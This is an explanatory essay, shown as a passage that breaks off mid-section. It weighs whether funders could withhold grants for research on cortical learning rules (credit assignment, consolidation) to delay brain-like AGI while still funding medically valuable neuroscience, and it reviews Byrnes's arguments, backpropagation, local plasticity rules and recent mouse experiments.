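# Can funders cut research on the brain's learning algorithms and keep medically valuable neuroscience?

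## What is the proposal, and what worry lies behind it?

Governments and medical charities fund a large part of neuroscience, the study of the nervous system. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) would like research into how the brain learns to advance slowly. The brain's learning algorithm is the set of rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons so that later behaviour improves. These writers think that someone who understood it might be able to build a very powerful AI, perhaps cheaply. But medicine also draws on neuroscience, so a funder who wanted to hold back knowledge of the learning algorithm would have to do it without holding back medical treatments.

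A funder might receive two grant applications that reviewers like and have money for both. One team wants to record from neurons in the cortex of mice while the animals learn a task, to find out what determines which of the cells' connections change after a mistake. The other team wants to know why neurons keep dying in the hours after a stroke. The proposal is that the funder should refuse the mouse study, purely because of AI risk, and pay for the stroke study.

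Nobody seems to have seriously proposed cutting research on the brain's learning algorithms, and no funder or government is known to have planned it. People who argue for delay mostly ask for more money for safer branches of neuroscience, or for treaties and professional norms against certain kinds of AI research. The cut is an inference from their arguments. If it would be better to understand the brain's learning algorithm later, and if funders influence when that happens, then withholding grants looks like the obvious way to delay it. Whether it's a good way depends on what exactly the worry is.

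### What the mouse study is about

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, central to perception, planning and many learned skills. Its neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. The stronger a synapse is, the more a signal arriving there does to make the next neuron fire or keep it from firing. Synaptic plasticity is lasting change in that strength, and neuroscientists generally think it is a main way the brain stores what it learns.

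Plasticity alone doesn't explain learning, because the right synapses have to change. Suppose a beginner at tennis serves into the net. Of the enormous number of synapses that took part in the serve, a few should get stronger, a few should weaken, and most should stay as they are, but nothing at any single synapse indicates where the ball went. Working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, is the problem of credit assignment.

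Engineers have a solution for artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units with adjustable connections. It goes by the name of backpropagation. Let L be a number that measures the network's error and w the strength of one connection. The method calculates ∂L/∂w, which is how much the error would change if w changed by a tiny amount, and then nudges w the other way:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

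Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The calculation starts from the error and runs backwards through the network until every connection has its own correction. Neurons have no obvious way to do this. The mouse team hopes to learn whether the cortex approximates this calculation or, if not, what it does instead.

Memory consolidation, a related topic, is the gradual process that makes fragile new memories last. It happens partly during sleep. It also matters to engineers, because any system that keeps learning has to take in new things without wrecking what it has already learned.

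Research on credit assignment and consolidation is usually basic research, which aims to understand how something works, whether or not a treatment follows. Clinical research studies patients, for instance by testing whether a drug limits the damage after a stroke. A funder that cut basic research and kept clinical research would reject both applications, because the stroke team is also doing laboratory work, on the mechanism of a disease, and that work is probably years from reaching any patient.

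### Byrnes's case for delay

The argument for delay comes from *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a post published on 30 April 2023 by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. Byrnes was writing for people who can speed up particular sciences by funding them or working in them. He presents the conclusions as his own opinions rather than a consensus, and he hopes only to do better than chance.

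In his theory, several parts of the brain run large learning algorithms, mainly the cortex, the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that helps with choosing actions) and the cerebellum (at the back, important for skilled movement). These parts can't do much at birth and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and the brainstem, which sit low in the brain, supply innate drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company.

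Some newer evidence supports this division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. It compares the number of neurons in each region (N) with the number of distinct cell types (T), and describes the relation as a power law, T ∝ Nᵏ. In the learning regions k is below one, so a bigger region is mostly more copies of the same few modules. Neuroscientists had once expected the cortex, as the seat of higher thought, to contain an extraordinary variety of cells, and one estimate was 1,000 types. In the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a neighbouring structure, the pallidum, k is above one, so types increase faster than neurons. This is what one would expect if the learning regions run a general-purpose procedure and the others consist of many small special-purpose circuits.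 However, the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its step from counting cell types to identifying algorithms is an interpretation.

The AI argument depends heavily on the cortex being largely uniform. Very similar patches of tissue handle vision, language and mathematics, apparently because they receive different inputs. The cortex may therefore use one learning rule, or a small family of them, and anyone who found it in a small part of the visual cortex would have found it for the whole cortex. A computer running that rule at sufficient scale would be a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same main principles as the human brain. Byrnes thinks that reverse-engineering the cortex would lead directly to knowledge of how to build superhuman AGI.

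The most important claim in the argument, that the brain's learning rule would be a major discovery for AI engineers, has the least evidence behind it. The cell atlases show repeated modules, but they can't show whether the rule inside those modules would be such a discovery or a slightly clumsy version of something already in use.

The worry is that a revelation about the cortex's learning rule would let people copy the rule without human drives. A learner needs something to count as success. AlphaZero, a chess program, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Chen and Macosko point out that all its brilliant strategy comes from that one definition. In people, the counterpart is a long list of innate pleasures and aversions, from thirst and pain to loneliness and embarrassment. A copy of the cortex's learning rule would come with none of these, so its builders would have to choose its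 drives. If they wanted the machine to care about people, nobody could tell them how human brains produce that caring.

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, before they understand the cortex, and ideally long before. He thinks the field is doing the reverse, because nearly all the researchers who are good at algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They are much more interested in how a reward signal changes the learner than in how the brain computes the reward. He also suspects that the cortex is easier to understand, which makes it even more likely to be understood first.

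Besides this argument about order, he has one about timing. He thinks understanding of the cortex should come later rather than sooner, because a later AGI leaves more years for alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems goals that people can live with. He also looks for reasons against delay. Delay makes it more likely that an unrelated AI programme reaches AGI first, which he doesn't see as clearly better or worse. International politics and computer security could improve or deteriorate, and chips will probably get cheaper. He gives these points little weight compared with the extra years for alignment research.

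A funding cut would serve the goal of delaying research on the brain's learning algorithms fairly directly. It would only half serve the goal of getting the hypothalamus research done first, since someone would still have to pay for that research.

The proposal also depends on AGI coming from something that resembles the brain, which is far from certain. Byrnes doubts that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will reach general intelligence. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he continued to argue that brain-inspired methods are perhaps the most plausible route. Many AI researchers disagree with him. Adam Marblestone, who likes Byrnes's theory of the brain and explains it at length in an essay for Asterisk, concedes that the theory has little to offer AI safety if sufficiently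 large language models are enough. Likewise, a funder whose cut delays the discovery of the cortical algorithm by five years gains nothing if a language model reaches general intelligence in three.

### Why Byrnes exempts wiring maps

Connectomics is the mapping of which neurons connect to which, usually from electron microscope images of very thin slices of brain. Byrnes favours it, as the title of his post suggests, even though a complete wiring diagram sounds like the first thing to withhold from anyone trying to copy the brain.

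His reason is that a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what the animal has learned and reveals little about the rule by which it learned. A trained language model is similar. It is a file of billions of connection strengths, and somebody who obtained the file could run the model but would have a hard time working out which training program produced those numbers. Neuroscientists also already have decades of papers on how the cortex is put together, plus a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million synapses. Mapping another thousand cubic millimetres would add more learned content but probably not much about the rule.

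The same technique should be more useful in the hypothalamus and brainstem, because the wiring there is largely the design itself. These regions contain hundreds of peculiar little circuits, and researchers have mostly lacked the patience to trace them except when they had a common disease to study. Hunger circuits, for instance, are well studied because of obesity. Cheap maps would help with the rest, including whatever produces loneliness or kindness, though researchers would still have to interpret the maps and do follow-up experiments.

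The exemption matters to funders now because mapping the connections in a brain is getting cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that put the cost of imaging all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at $200–300 million. Human checking of the traced connections would have cost another $7–21 billion, and the project could have taken 17 years. The essay estimates that it would now take about five years and $100 million. The savings come from a gel that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the checking. This is one author's forecast for a project nobody has completed, but it shows how much money might soon go to a kind of neuroscience that Byrnes would keep but a careless cut would defund.

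Some supporters of delay don't accept the exemption. A map of the whole brain includes the cortex, so it would surely help a programmer who wanted to imitate a block of cortex without understanding it. A defender of the exemption can reply that such an imitation would contain what the mouse knew. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, and the worrying ability is figuring out something new. The strength of this reply depends on whether researchers can work out the rule for changing synapses from a snapshot of a very large number of them, which nobody knows yet.

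### Is partial understanding the dangerous stage?

Wiring maps are also a step towards whole brain emulation, a computer program that behaves as a human being would, over years as well as seconds. Byrnes counts this in favour of connectomics, because an emulated person would have human motives and might do a great deal of alignment research very fast. But he admits that once scientists understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they could also build a brain-like AGI without emulating anybody, and someone probably would. If good maps already exist by then, he thinks that with effort and luck emulation might arrive a year or two before brain-like AGI.

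Some opponents of emulation research take that difficulty much more seriously. They agree that a finished emulation would be worth having. Their objection concerns everything before the finish. Solve nearly all of the problems and there's a human mind in the computer, with human values. Solve some fraction of them, anywhere between 5% and 95%, and there's only a collection of powerful parts, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over several days. AI companies could take the parts, scale them up and train them for their own purposes. (The percentages are there to give the shape of the idea. Nobody measured them.)

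The opponents think a project could not skip this middle stage, because brain science advances piecemeal and some mechanisms are understood decades before others. Where researchers can't observe a mechanism, they'll be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, adjusting the model until it performs well. They object that this tends to make the model more capable without making it more human. A secret project that published nothing until it had modeled a complete person would avoid the problem, but it would have to stay large, well funded and free of leaks for many years.

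The link to the mouse study is learning. An emulation of only the brain's fast electrical activity, without plasticity, might pass for a human for half a minute. It would then fail because it couldn't form a lasting memory or a new concept, and it would be roughly as useful as existing language models. A real emulation also needs the slower changes that happen at synapses and inside cells over minutes, hours and days. These changes are the subject of research on credit assignment and consolidation, and by this argument they're also the most dangerous parts to understand only partially.

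The same argument includes a concession that weakens the case for refusing to fund the mouse study. On this view, emulation is so hard that the normal course of neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The argument is aimed at research organised around the goal of emulation, because such research can succeed only by passing through the dangerous stage. A lone grant on cortical credit assignment has no such goal. It would still be a worry if it made the brain's algorithms noticeably less obscure, which the mouse team would count as success, so the probability of harm is lower but not zero.

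*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations, even simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, there is less to fear from partial emulations too. That doesn't necessarily follow, though, because opponents worry about what AI developers could borrow from the brain. A copied piece of cortex that couldn't compete with an AI system could still improve one that incorporated it, if the brain contains an ingredient that AI developers lack.

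### Do AI developers already have the learning rules?

In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. An architecture is the layout of the network. A learning rule, such as backpropagation, turns errors into changes in the network's connections. A training signal defines what counts as an error or a success. He thinks AI research has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals, and he expects the remaining surprises from neuroscience to be about them.

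The history he tells fits this reasonably well. In the early years of deep learning, AI researchers borrowed from the brain. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games replayed its past experience as it learned, much as the hippocampus (a structure important for new memories) seems to replay recent events. Later progress came mostly from simple, general methods with huge amounts of computing power and data, and the architecture behind today's language models draws little on neuroscience.

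Young songbirds illustrate what Marblestone means by surprises in training signals. A bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons fire according to whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it, so the bird's brain evaluates its own singing. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and the song stays as it is. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving a different compartment of its learning centre. These training signals are more elaborate than a chess program's +1 and −1, and he thinks AI researchers could learn from them.

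If he's right, the proposal loses most of its point. Refusing to fund the mouse study would keep from AI developers a learning rule that does about the same thing as one they've used for years. The loss to neuroscience, and any loss to medicine, would be as large as before. Research on the hypothalamus would still deserve the money, as Byrnes argues, but most of the reason for denying it to research on the cortex would be gone.

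The interesting work also falls on both sides of the line a funder would have to draw. In Byrnes's theory, some circuits learn to predict what the innate drives are about to do. Those predictions could link a built-in reaction such as shame to a learned idea such as "a scientist whose work I admire". He expects these circuits to be mainly in the striatum, which he places on the learning side of his division. From its title and methods, a grant to study them would look very much like research on the brain's learning algorithm. But the work could also help explain illness, since Marblestone's essay suggests that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may come from faults in the brain's internal teaching.

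The essay itself gives a reason to be cautious about its broad verdict of "substantially mastered". Marblestone notes that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. Human brains go on learning for decades without having to start again, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn continuously too. Many AI researchers think a model that already knows enough can do without continuous learning. If they're wrong, AI developers have yet to master at least one thing brains do when they learn, and it is closer to memory consolidation than to credit assignment. A funder who refused a credit-assignment grant out of worry about AI risk would then have refused the wrong one. That funder would have had more reason to look hard at an application to study how sleeping animals keep old memories while they store new ones.

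## What does research on the brain's learning algorithms find?

Nobody has found the cortex's learning rule. Researchers have a clear idea of why the problem is hard and have proposed several rival theories, and a few recent experiments in live mice test parts of those theories. Most of the theories start from backpropagation, because no other method has solved credit assignment in very large networks.

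### Backpropagation in a chain of three neurons

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, which excites neuron C. The connection from A to B has a strength of 0.5, and the connection from B to C has a strength of 3. Each neuron's activity is the previous neuron's activity times the strength of the connection between them. If A's activity is 2, then B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and C's is 1 × 3 = 3. C's activity should have been 5, so the error at C is 5 − 3 = 2.

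B needs an error of its own before the first connection can change. Backpropagation gets it by multiplying the error at C by the strength of the connection that leads there:

error at B = 2 × 3 = 6

B's error is bigger than C's because one extra unit of activity in B adds three units in C. Each connection then changes by the activity of the sending neuron, times the error of the receiving neuron, times the small step size η. With η = 0.01, the changes are:

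A to B: 0.01 × 2 × 6 = 0.12

B to C: 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02

The strengths become 0.62 and 3.02. The same input now gives B an activity of 1.24 and C about 3.74, so the error has fallen from 2 to 1.26. Further rounds remove the remaining error.

In a larger network, B would feed many neurons, and its error would be the sum of their errors, each multiplied by the strength of B's connection to that neuron. The calculation would then move back another layer. Tracing errors back this way is useful because a mistake often has several sources. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie partly in the visual areas, partly in the speech areas and partly in between, and all of them have to change together.

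### Why neurons can't obviously do this

Changing the connection from A to B correctly required the number 6, which came from the error at C and the strength of the synapse between B and C. Both are far from the synapse between A and B. A computer program can look up any number in the network, but biological synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join.

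Nerve fibres running from C back to B could carry the error, and the cortex has many feedback fibres. But they would have to multiply the error by exactly 3, the strength of the forward connection, and then by 3.02 after the first lesson changes that strength. Theorists call this the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always. Even when they do, something would have to keep the two strengths equal.

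Real neurons also fire in all-or-nothing spikes, while backpropagation assumes smoothly varying activity. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that backpropagation requires coordination across the whole network. For about 30 years, objections like these convinced most neuroscientists that the brain couldn't use backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz think theorists have since shown that the brain could use something close to it, though that doesn't mean it does.

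### Rules that use only local signals

The oldest candidate is Hebb's rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. In its simplest form:

Δw = η × (activity of sending neuron) × (activity of receiving neuron)

In the three-neuron chain, both connections would get stronger on every trial, whether C's activity was too low or too high, because the rule doesn't take error into account. A network using the rule can still learn which things occur together.

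Three-factor rules make room for one. When two connected neurons are active together, the synapse between them acquires an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical mark that fades. The strength changes only if a third signal arrives before the mark has gone:

Δw = η × M × e

Here e is the size of the trace and M is the third signal. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* explains that M is usually a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many neurons at once. The trace lasts long enough to link an action to its result, so if a mouse presses a lever and gets water two seconds later, the synapses that contributed to the press can still strengthen.

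This rule takes only a few lines of code. But M is the same for every synapse it reaches, so if a million synapses took part in a successful attempt, they all get the same reward, including those that made success less likely. Over many attempts the rule favors the useful synapses, but Whittington and Bogacz report that such learning is slow and works poorly in larger networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of training methods by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), likewise identifies the lack of deep credit assignment as the main weakness of three-factor rules. A more elaborate related method, e-prop, uses eligibility traces to train networks of spiking neurons whose signals loop back, but researchers have demonstrated it only at small to medium scale.

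### Getting an error back to the right neuron

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that a network can still learn when its feedback path multiplies errors by fixed random numbers instead of copying the strengths of the forward connections. This avoids the weight transport problem.

The three-neuron chain shows how this can work. Suppose the feedback path multiplies C's error by −0.7 instead of 3. The error at B then has the wrong sign, so the A-to-B connection weakens when it should strengthen, and C's activity falls from 3 to about −5. (Negative activity here means firing below the normal rate.) As this happens, B's activity also turns negative, so the usual rule for the last connection starts to weaken it until its strength is negative too. Now −0.7 has the right sign, and C's activity climbs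 to 5. The method is called feedback alignment because the forward connections adapt to the feedback path.

Random feedback is easy to program, but brain-like methods have been hard to get working on difficult problems. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites a 2018 test by Bartunov and colleagues, who found that such algorithms generally performed poorly beyond simple benchmarks.

Other theories don't need a separate error signal. Suppose a teacher supplies the right answer and C's activity rises from 3 towards 5. The size of the rise is the error. If synapses onto C changed in proportion to how fast C's activity was rising, they would make the same change as backpropagation. A well-known plasticity rule does roughly this. It strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising,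 more of its spikes come after a given input than before it, so on balance the synapse strengthens. The theory still needs a signal to stop plasticity when there's no right answer to learn from. Whittington and Bogacz consider it unclear whether the brain has one.

Another group of theories places the error in one part of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites. The basal dendrites spread out near the cell body, while the apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the cortex, where it receives feedback from other areas. In the dendritic error model, nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict this feedback and cancel it. If a higher area then receives a correction, its feedback no longer matches the prediction, and the difference left in the apical dendrite is that neuron's error.

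The leftover signal has to affect synapses elsewhere on the cell, and it may do so through bursts of spikes. Strong input to the apical dendrite lets calcium in and can cause a plateau potential, a voltage surge that lasts much longer than an ordinary spike. The neuron then fires several spikes in quick succession. Under burst-dependent plasticity, these bursts change the cell's synapses, while ordinary spikes mostly pass information on. An error signal could therefore reach the whole neuron without extra connections.

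In Whittington and Bogacz's comparison, the dendritic error model misread about 1.96% of handwritten digits. Predictive coding, a related theory in which separate neurons hold the errors, misread about 1.7%. Conventional networks do about as well, but reading digits is very easy by the standards of modern AI. Both models also include precise one-to-one connections that nobody has found in the cortex. Theorists are still working on more realistic circuits. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of several cortical areas in which some populations of pyramidal cells represent the world and others carry errors.

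### What would an AI engineer gain from these theories?

Engineers could run any of these models today, since they exist as equations and simulations, but most are attempts to reproduce backpropagation's results with mechanisms a brain might have, and engineers already have backpropagation. Of the 32 combinations of network and training method that Al Mubasher and Awad classify, 16 use backpropagation or another exact global method, and seven use approximate or indirect versions. They find no alternative that works as widely and at the same scale without backpropagation's biologically awkward assumptions. They say their assessment on scale would change if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation, with similar computing power, on a standard million-image recognition task or in a large language model. These findings support Marblestone's view that AI developers have little to learn from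 neuroscience about learning rules.

A local rule could still be useful for training networks on neuromorphic chips. Today's AI chips suit backpropagation, which involves huge blocks of identical arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips work more like brains, keeping memory and processing in the same place and communicating with spikes. Intel's Loihi chip beat conventional methods more than a thousandfold on a combined measure of energy and time, though only on a kind of problem that suited it. Engineers still train large spiking networks on ordinary chips and then move them to neuromorphic ones, because no known local rule is good enough to train them there. If the cortex has such a rule, it might make training much cheaper, even if it didn't let networks learn anything new. That would be a real reason to worry about cheap, powerful AI, but the savings would depend on suitable hardware as well as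 the discovery of the rule.

AI researchers are still interested in how the brain assigns credit. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, argues that finding this out could be valuable.

### Teaching signals in the mouse cortex

The mouse study in the funder's pile resembles an experiment that Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues at MIT published in *Nature* in February 2026. An article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the problem they had to get around. If you record someone's brain while they learn the piano, you can see activity changing, but you don't know which neurons should become more active to improve the playing, so you can't tell whether any neuron is receiving the right instructions.

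The team solved this by choosing which neurons the mouse had to control. They connected eight to ten neurons in its cortex to a visual display through a brain-computer interface. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and others less. At first it succeeded only occasionally, by luck, but within a week it had learned to do so on purpose. Throughout the training, Francioni used a microscope and fluorescent markers to record activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies.

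The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, matching the opposite changes they had to make. When the researchers suppressed these signals by interfering with the dendrites, the mice didn't learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. A signal broadcast widely, like dopamine, couldn't have the same effect because both groups would receive the same signal.

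The finding is good evidence that the cortex can deliver an error to the right neuron. But the chosen neurons controlled the display directly, like C in the three-neuron chain. Backpropagation can also assign an error to a neuron like B, which affects the result only through other neurons. That is the harder part of credit assignment, and the experiment doesn't show whether the cortex can do it. Nor does it establish how the brain calculates the signals. Engineers can't yet turn the finding into a program, and conventional networks already give every unit its own error. Still, Harnett's next questions include how the cortex learns and whether the answer can produce better brain-inspired models. People worried about brain-like AGI would prefer that he not answer those questions soon.

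### More than one rule in a single neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), at the University of California San Diego, tracked individual synapses in mice to find out which ones got stronger during learning. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, published in *Science* in April 2025, they imaged pyramidal neurons near the surface of the motor cortex while the mice learned to press a lever after a tone to get water. The mice became faster and more consistent over two weeks, according to PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*.

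What made a synapse strengthen depended on where it was. On the basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired, much as Hebb's rule predicts. On the apical dendrites, the better predictor was whether neighbouring synapses were active at the same time. Stopping the neurons from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but made no difference on the apical ones, so the two rules seem to be separate.

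An earlier experiment suggests the same. For *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (2022), Godenzini, Shai and Palmer taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound produced larger responses in the topmost branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal branches.

These results complicate the idea that the cortex runs one simple rule, but they don't refute it, since two rules repeated in every patch of cortex would still be a small number. Ignacio Morgado, a psychobiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, concluded that the brain's mechanisms for strengthening synapses are more varied and complex than previously known. He thought the work would mainly interest specialists in the physiology of neurons.

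UC San Diego's announcement, *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, suggests that AI designers could also use several learning rules within one unit. This wouldn't be hard to try, but a designer would have to guess what the second rule is for, because the researchers don't yet know what a neuron gains from having it and plan to investigate.

### Learning from one event

The hippocampus has a learning rule that looks quite different. In 2017 a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia reported recordings made inside hippocampal neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The 27 neurons in this experiment didn't fire selectively in any spot at first. After a plateau potential occurred, either naturally or because the researchers caused one, the neuron fired on later laps around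 the place where the mouse had been at the time.

When the plateaus were natural, they had to occur on an average of only 1.4 laps to produce the change. Inputs strengthened if they were active up to about 3.8 seconds before the plateau, whereas the standard rules require the two neurons to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other. The researchers checked this by comparing running speeds. A faster mouse covers more ground in the same few seconds, so its place cells should respond over a longer stretch of track, and they did.

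The team then reproduced the effect in slices of mouse brain. Five pairings of an input with a plateau roughly tripled the strength of the synapses when the two came together. The effect was still clear when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it. They called the rule behavioural time-scale plasticity. It resembles a three-factor rule with the plateau as the third factor, except that the signal is confined to one neuron instead of being broadcast to thousands.

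What a neuron learns can help an animal predict what is coming. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a review of the evidence for three-factor rules, gives the example of a rodent in a maze. If a neuron learns to respond over the 50 centimetres before a junction, the rodent has information about the junction several seconds before reaching it.

Later work made the rule more precise. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that a plateau strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so it can shift a neuron's preferred place as well as create one. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons averaged about 23 laps with almost no activity at a location, then acquired a place field there in a single lap. *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*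 (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the mechanism to CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active for some time after calcium enters the cell. Mice with an altered version of the enzyme had a severe deficit in this kind of plasticity.

This rule is probably the closest of the discoveries described here to something an engineer could use. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, reduced it to a mathematical model simple enough to analyse completely. ModelDB's *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* provides free simulation code for the original model. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* applies the rule to a network that has to store a memory after one experience.

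However, AI developers already have ways of storing something after one exposure. A language model can keep a new fact in the text it is processing, or a program can put the fact in a database and retrieve it later. It would be more impressive for a network to store the fact in its own connections and use it together with what it had already learned, without losing any of that earlier learning.

### How can a brain learn new things without losing old ones?

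Suppose a small network predicts whether an animal can fly. It has one connection from a unit for "bird" and another from a unit for "penguin", and its output is the sum of the strengths of the connections from whichever units are on. So far it has been trained only on birds that can fly. The bird connection has a strength of 1 and the penguin connection has a strength of 0, so the output for a sparrow is 1, which means the network predicts that a sparrow can fly.

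Now the network trains on penguins, for which the right output is 0. Both units are on, the output is 1 + 0 = 1, and backpropagation divides the correction equally between the two connections, which end up at 0.5 and −0.5. The output for a penguin is now correct, but the output for a sparrow has fallen to 0.5. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and in a large network it can affect skills unrelated to the new training.

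Mixing in sparrows fixes the problem. One sparrow returns the bird connection to 1. Another penguin moves the two connections to 0.75 and −0.75, and another sparrow returns the bird connection to 1. As the two animals keep alternating, the connections settle at 1 and −1, which gives the right answer for both.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain itself mixes new experiences with old ones as it learns. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores a new experience, such as a first visit to the penguin house, in synapses separate from the cortex. Behavioural time-scale plasticity is a plausible way for it to do this. The cortex learns slowly, by small changes over many examples. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates the stored experience among other memories, and each repetition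 changes the cortex a little. Eventually the cortex can recall the experience without the hippocampus. Neuroscientists call this gradual transfer systems consolidation.

The best-known evidence for replay comes from rats. Place cells that fire one after another as a rat runs along a track tend to fire in the same order while it sleeps afterwards, often much faster. The theory requires this kind of activity, but replay alone doesn't prove that the cortex is learning from it.

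The basic replay algorithm is easy for engineers to copy, and DeepMind's Atari program used a version of it. Developers can also mix old training data with new when they update a language model. This takes more computation as the old data grows, and a machine that learned for decades couldn't keep rehearsing everything. The brain seems to need to replay only a small selection. If neuroscientists worked out how it chooses what to replay, engineers might be able to try the same method quite quickly, because they would only have to change which examples a program trains on.

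Replay may not be the brain's only way of protecting old memories. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found that when mice learned different movement tasks, calcium spikes occurred on different dendritic branches of the same neurons in the motor cortex. Keeping tasks on separate branches could stop a new one from overwriting an old one. In 2017 DeepMind researchers, drawing partly on neuroscience, published a method to prevent similar overwriting in artificial neural networks by making the connections that matter most for old tasks harder to change.

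AI developers already have simple versions of both replay and protection, but these haven't yet produced the continuous learning that Marblestone finds missing from AI. Developers could therefore still learn something new from consolidation research, unless the simple versions turn out to be enough at a larger scale.

### Who paid, and what medical reasons did they have?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, supported two of the three mouse experiments. Grant numbers indicate that the NIH institutes for neurology, deafness and mental health funded the lever-pressing study.

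| Experiment | Named funders | Health reason given | AI use suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds-long plasticity in the hippocampus (2017) | Howard Hughes Medical Institute; NIH BRAIN Initiative | None | A biological basis for rules proposed in machine learning |
| Two rules in one neuron (Wright and colleagues) | Four NIH research grants and a training grant; National Science Foundation; Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain; Schmidt AI in Science Fellowship | Addiction, post-traumatic stress disorder, Alzheimer's disease, autism | Several learning rules within one unit |
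| Teaching signals in cortical dendrites (Francioni and colleagues) | Y. Eva Tan Fellowship at MIT, for Francioni | None | Better brain-inspired AI |

The reasons in the table come from the 2017 article and from the two universities' announcements of the newer studies. An announcement can leave out a medical purpose that appears in a grant application, so the funders of Francioni's study may have had one even though its entry is blank.

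Any health reasons given for this research are general. Jake Wright, first author of the lever-pressing study, points out in UC San Diego's announcement that many brain diseases involve synapses that work badly. He hopes that knowing how the brain normally learns will help researchers understand what has gone wrong. That hope is sensible, but the announcement doesn't name a drug or therapy that would result.

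## Which treatments came from studies of cortical plasticity?

Wright's hope has come true at least once. Since 2021, American doctors have been able to treat some stroke patients with a device that originated in experiments on how the cortex of healthy rats adapts to sounds. Experiments on kittens and monkeys have also influenced how doctors treat cataracts in children and help other patients recover from strokes. We can use these histories to test the claim that medicine needs research on cortical learning.

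For each treatment, a funder would want to know whether a ban on such research would have stopped it, how many years it took to arrive, and what kind of knowledge it used. Knowing that the cortex changes, or at what age it changes most easily, is different from knowing the rule by which it changes. If doctors need to know only that the cortex changes, a funder might be able to keep the rule from AI developers without taking much from patients.

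### Changing a rat's map of sound

The primary auditory cortex of a rat is arranged by pitch, with neurons that respond best to low notes at one end and neurons that respond best to high notes at the other. By the 1990s neuroscientists knew that maps like this could change in adult animals. After Michael Merzenich and his colleagues amputated an owl monkey's middle finger, the part of the cortex that had served it began to respond to the fingers on either side. Training could also change a map, but apparently only if the animal was paying attention. When two groups of monkeys received the same sounds and touches, the sound map changed in the group whose task depended on sounds, and the touch map changed in the other group.

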